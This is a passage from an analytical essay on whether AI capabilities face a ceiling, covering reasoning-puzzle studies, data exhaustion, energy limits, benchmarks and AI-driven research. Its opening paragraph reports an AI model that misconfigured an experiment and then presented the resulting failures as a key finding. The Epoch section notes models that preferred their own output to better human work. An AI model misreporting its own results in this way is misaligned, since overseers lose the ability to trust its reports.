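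Models still made confident false claims in late 2026, but some of these had little to do with missing facts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked leading models to do the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. All the information it needed to avoid this was in its own settings, so neither the diagonal argument nor the argument from rare facts explains the mistake.

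### Reasoning that collapses on larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, measured a ceiling directly, using puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who have to cross a river. It compared pairs of models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, in which only the first wrote a long chain of thought before answering.

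Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while generating less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both "collapsed to zero". Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models run into the same "fundamental limitations" as plain ones, but on harder puzzles.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected within weeks. Its human author's acknowledgments credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections:

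- **Length.** Some answers were too long for the models to write. In the disk puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, a solution for N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. That is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the larger puzzle needs about 330,000 tokens, more than the models of the time could write in one answer.
- **Impossible puzzles.** Some of the river crossings had no solution, so the automatic grading counted every response to them as a failure. With a boat for three, for example, six couples can never all get across under the usual rules.
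- **Difficulty.** The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. The Tower of Hanoi takes very many moves, but a program of a few lines can produce them all. A river crossing needs far fewer moves, yet each of them can require a search.

The reply does not account for every failure. At the same rate, ten disks take only about 10,000 tokens, so the length limit would not explain a collapse there. Compounding errors would explain part of it. A model with a 0.1% chance of error on each move completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 could not carry out long mechanical procedures without mistakes.

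Concluding that there is a general ceiling on reasoning also requires assuming that writing out every move by hand is a fair test of reasoning, and few people would pass that test either. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi would write the short program instead, so the reply recommends accepting different forms of answer. The collapse also doesn't show a fixed limit, because any system that makes occasional slips will fail at some puzzle size, and that size grows as the slips become rarer.

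Later models have done very well on other hard problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. These tests do not repeat the Apple experiment, but the scores are evidence against the idea that reasoning models in 2025 had reached the limit of what they could solve.

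Such a boundary can move quickly, as it did in mathematics. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had prepared for the test (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). By the end of November, AI had proved the Yang–Mills result, the quantum conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

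### Running out of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people and compared it with the growth of training sets. They found that if the trend continued, developers would be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The projected date changes little with the size of the stock, because training sets grow exponentially. If the largest sets double every year, a stock ten times as large as today's biggest set lasts a little over three years, and one a hundred times as large lasts less than seven. A tenfold error in the estimate therefore moves the date by only about three years. The projection does depend on training sets continuing to grow at the old rate.

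Villalobos and colleagues suggested three ways for progress to continue after the text runs out: generating synthetic data, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and using data more efficiently. People who cite the projection as evidence of a ceiling also assume that better models need ever more new human text.

Some evidence already supports the third route. In Dwarkesh Patel's experiments, much of the advantage of newer text came from better filtering of web pages. The same stock of text can therefore train better models than it once did, though filtering cannot improve forever.

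A model that trains on its own unfiltered synthetic text learns nothing new about the world and may amplify its mistakes, but this changes when something outside the model can check the results. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of a thousand. In a thousand independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and if a checker can identify the successful attempt, training can reward it. This is *reinforcement learning* with a checkable goal. The calculation uses the same formula as LeCun's argument but has the opposite implication, because one success among many attempts is enough.

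A proof checker, a set of software tests or a game's rules can supply such a check using few resources and no additional human text. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research and large investments in ordinary training on text, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed. The newest models therefore show that progress has continued into the predicted period, but not how much of it came from checked synthetic data.

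The remedy is also limited because many tasks have no easy and accurate way to check answers. This may partly explain why Hong and colleagues found models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgement. Human examples and graders for those tasks could remain scarce. Geman and his co-authors made a similar argument about labelled images in 1992, and it failed because a new source of examples appeared. The stock of human text will not grow in the same way, so the present argument holds only if checkers and better data efficiency cannot make up for the shortage.

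### Power, chips and money

Claims based on physical limits are the easiest to take seriously, because they don't depend on a theorem applying to real networks. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies, an average of about 114 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase in electricity use, according to Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026). The agency lists delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as constraints, and it expects that developers will not build all the planned projects.

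AI developers could also run short of money and public consent. Linford (2026), in *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout*, reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost about $1.8 trillion in value in early November, as investors took account of local votes against data centres. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters voted to make subsidised data centres post bonds. US voters passed about 38 of 44 such limits in that election.

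The agency's figure is a projection of demand and construction, not an estimate of the most that a power system could supply. A model's performance also depends on how much useful arithmetic its developer gets from each unit of electricity and how well the training method uses that arithmetic. Inferring an AI ceiling from the figure therefore requires assuming that these cannot improve fast enough to make up for slower growth in power.

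In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, a rate that multiplies their size by about 1,000 in five years. If electricity doubles over five years and chips do twice as much arithmetic per unit of energy every two years, total arithmetic grows by a factor of only about 11. To keep growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would have to take a much larger share of all the power, which they can do for a while but not indefinitely.

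Growth in computation could therefore slow well before 2030 without stopping. The slowdown would affect performance less than computation, because each tenfold increase in computation tends to add a roughly similar gain on many measures. If that pattern holds, an 11-fold increase would give about a third of the gain from a 1,000-fold increase.

Better methods have the opposite effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI report that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Another report estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

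Falling prices weaken any argument that assumes a given ability will keep costing what it does today. The 1988 DARPA panel made a similar mistake about processors. Falling prices do not guarantee better leading models, because less computing power is left for training if most of it goes to running cheap agents. Current limits on electrical power and construction could reasonably lead a forecaster to expect slower progress in the next few years, but they give no reason to expect a particular level of ability that AI will never exceed.

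### Uneven results on real and easy tasks

Recent measurements of 2026 models' capabilities conflict, largely because the tests have different standards. The table shows the best results from several of these tests.

| Test | Standard for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | right answers to very hard mathematics problems | 98% |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try | right answers to questions that are easy for people | 98% |
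| The same, tested for consistency | right across repeated tries and close variants | 92.4% |
| Epoch AI's own work, November | share of the standards for an employee that the work met | 82% |
| Remote Labor Index | freelance work at least as good as a professional's | 16.1% |
| GDPx | agent tasks in eleven valuable fields | 12% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real projects worth $144,000 in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Eight months later the best was Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since replaced, at 16.1%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. Work that is nearly good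 enough counts as a failure, so the score can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, covers fields including chip design, law and biology. Its designers deliberately made it hard for the leading models of November 2026. A score of 12% on a new test designed this way is little evidence of a ceiling, since the designers choose the starting score.

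Epoch AI's study is more informative because its tasks were not selected to defeat models. Staff gave models work that they regularly do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and every result needed to be revised or redone. On one design task, a model produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

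Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The last two habits keep errors from being caught, so they support a limited form of LeCun's argument.

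The ceiling may not be fixed, though. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Staff now partly automate that step. The result for Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82% in only a few weeks, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

#### Consistency and vision

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often models fail at things nearly everyone can do. One of its 544 questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

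Many companies need the second number more than the first. A process that handles 10,000 routine cases a day with a 3% error rate produces 300 mistakes a day, and someone has to find them. But the same models could solve almost every group of related questions if they had several tries. So they mostly had the ability but used it inconsistently, which is a different problem from being unable to do the task.

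Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had got wrong in four tries, and they required that a failure look absurd, so their test cannot measure how common such failures are in ordinary use. The gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst, so it shrinks as models improve.

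Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 short questions that people find easy, and also found consistent weaknesses on tasks such as counting, reading text in images and following moving objects. These results make vision the most plausible place for a present ceiling.

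*FlowBench* (2026) gives reason for doubt even there. It tested people and models on the positions of objects in real scenes. On questions such as how many objects lie within a certain distance, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. On simpler questions about which of two objects is closer, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that judges distances better than people but miscounts steaming mugs has uneven vision, which fits poorly with a single limit on vision.

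#### Learning from experience

The most serious newer claim may be that models do not learn from practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test from July in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. A person would get better with practice, but Epoch saw "little evidence of AI learning from experience."

If this holds more widely, it matters a great deal, because people get good at most jobs by doing them. More training before release would not directly remove it, unlike the problems in the five arguments above. But the evidence comes from one game and the models of mid-2026, and it does not show that a better way of storing and using past attempts would fail. Supporting a ceiling would require results that stay flat as models improve, across several tasks and with methods designed to use past attempts.

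#### AI that builds AI

Some people expect AI to break through any ceiling by improving itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

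These facts are consistent because the parts of a job that a machine does not do limit how much faster the whole job gets. If AI does half of the work instantly and the other half takes as long as before, the job takes half as long, and a better coding tool cannot shorten it further. Research also has to wait for experiments to run, so faster coding can leave the total time almost unchanged.

In an interview published seven weeks later, on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He has an interest in presenting the lab as accelerating, and faster releases do not necessarily mean faster progress. The October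 report is the better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on a measured index, but the pace may have changed since.
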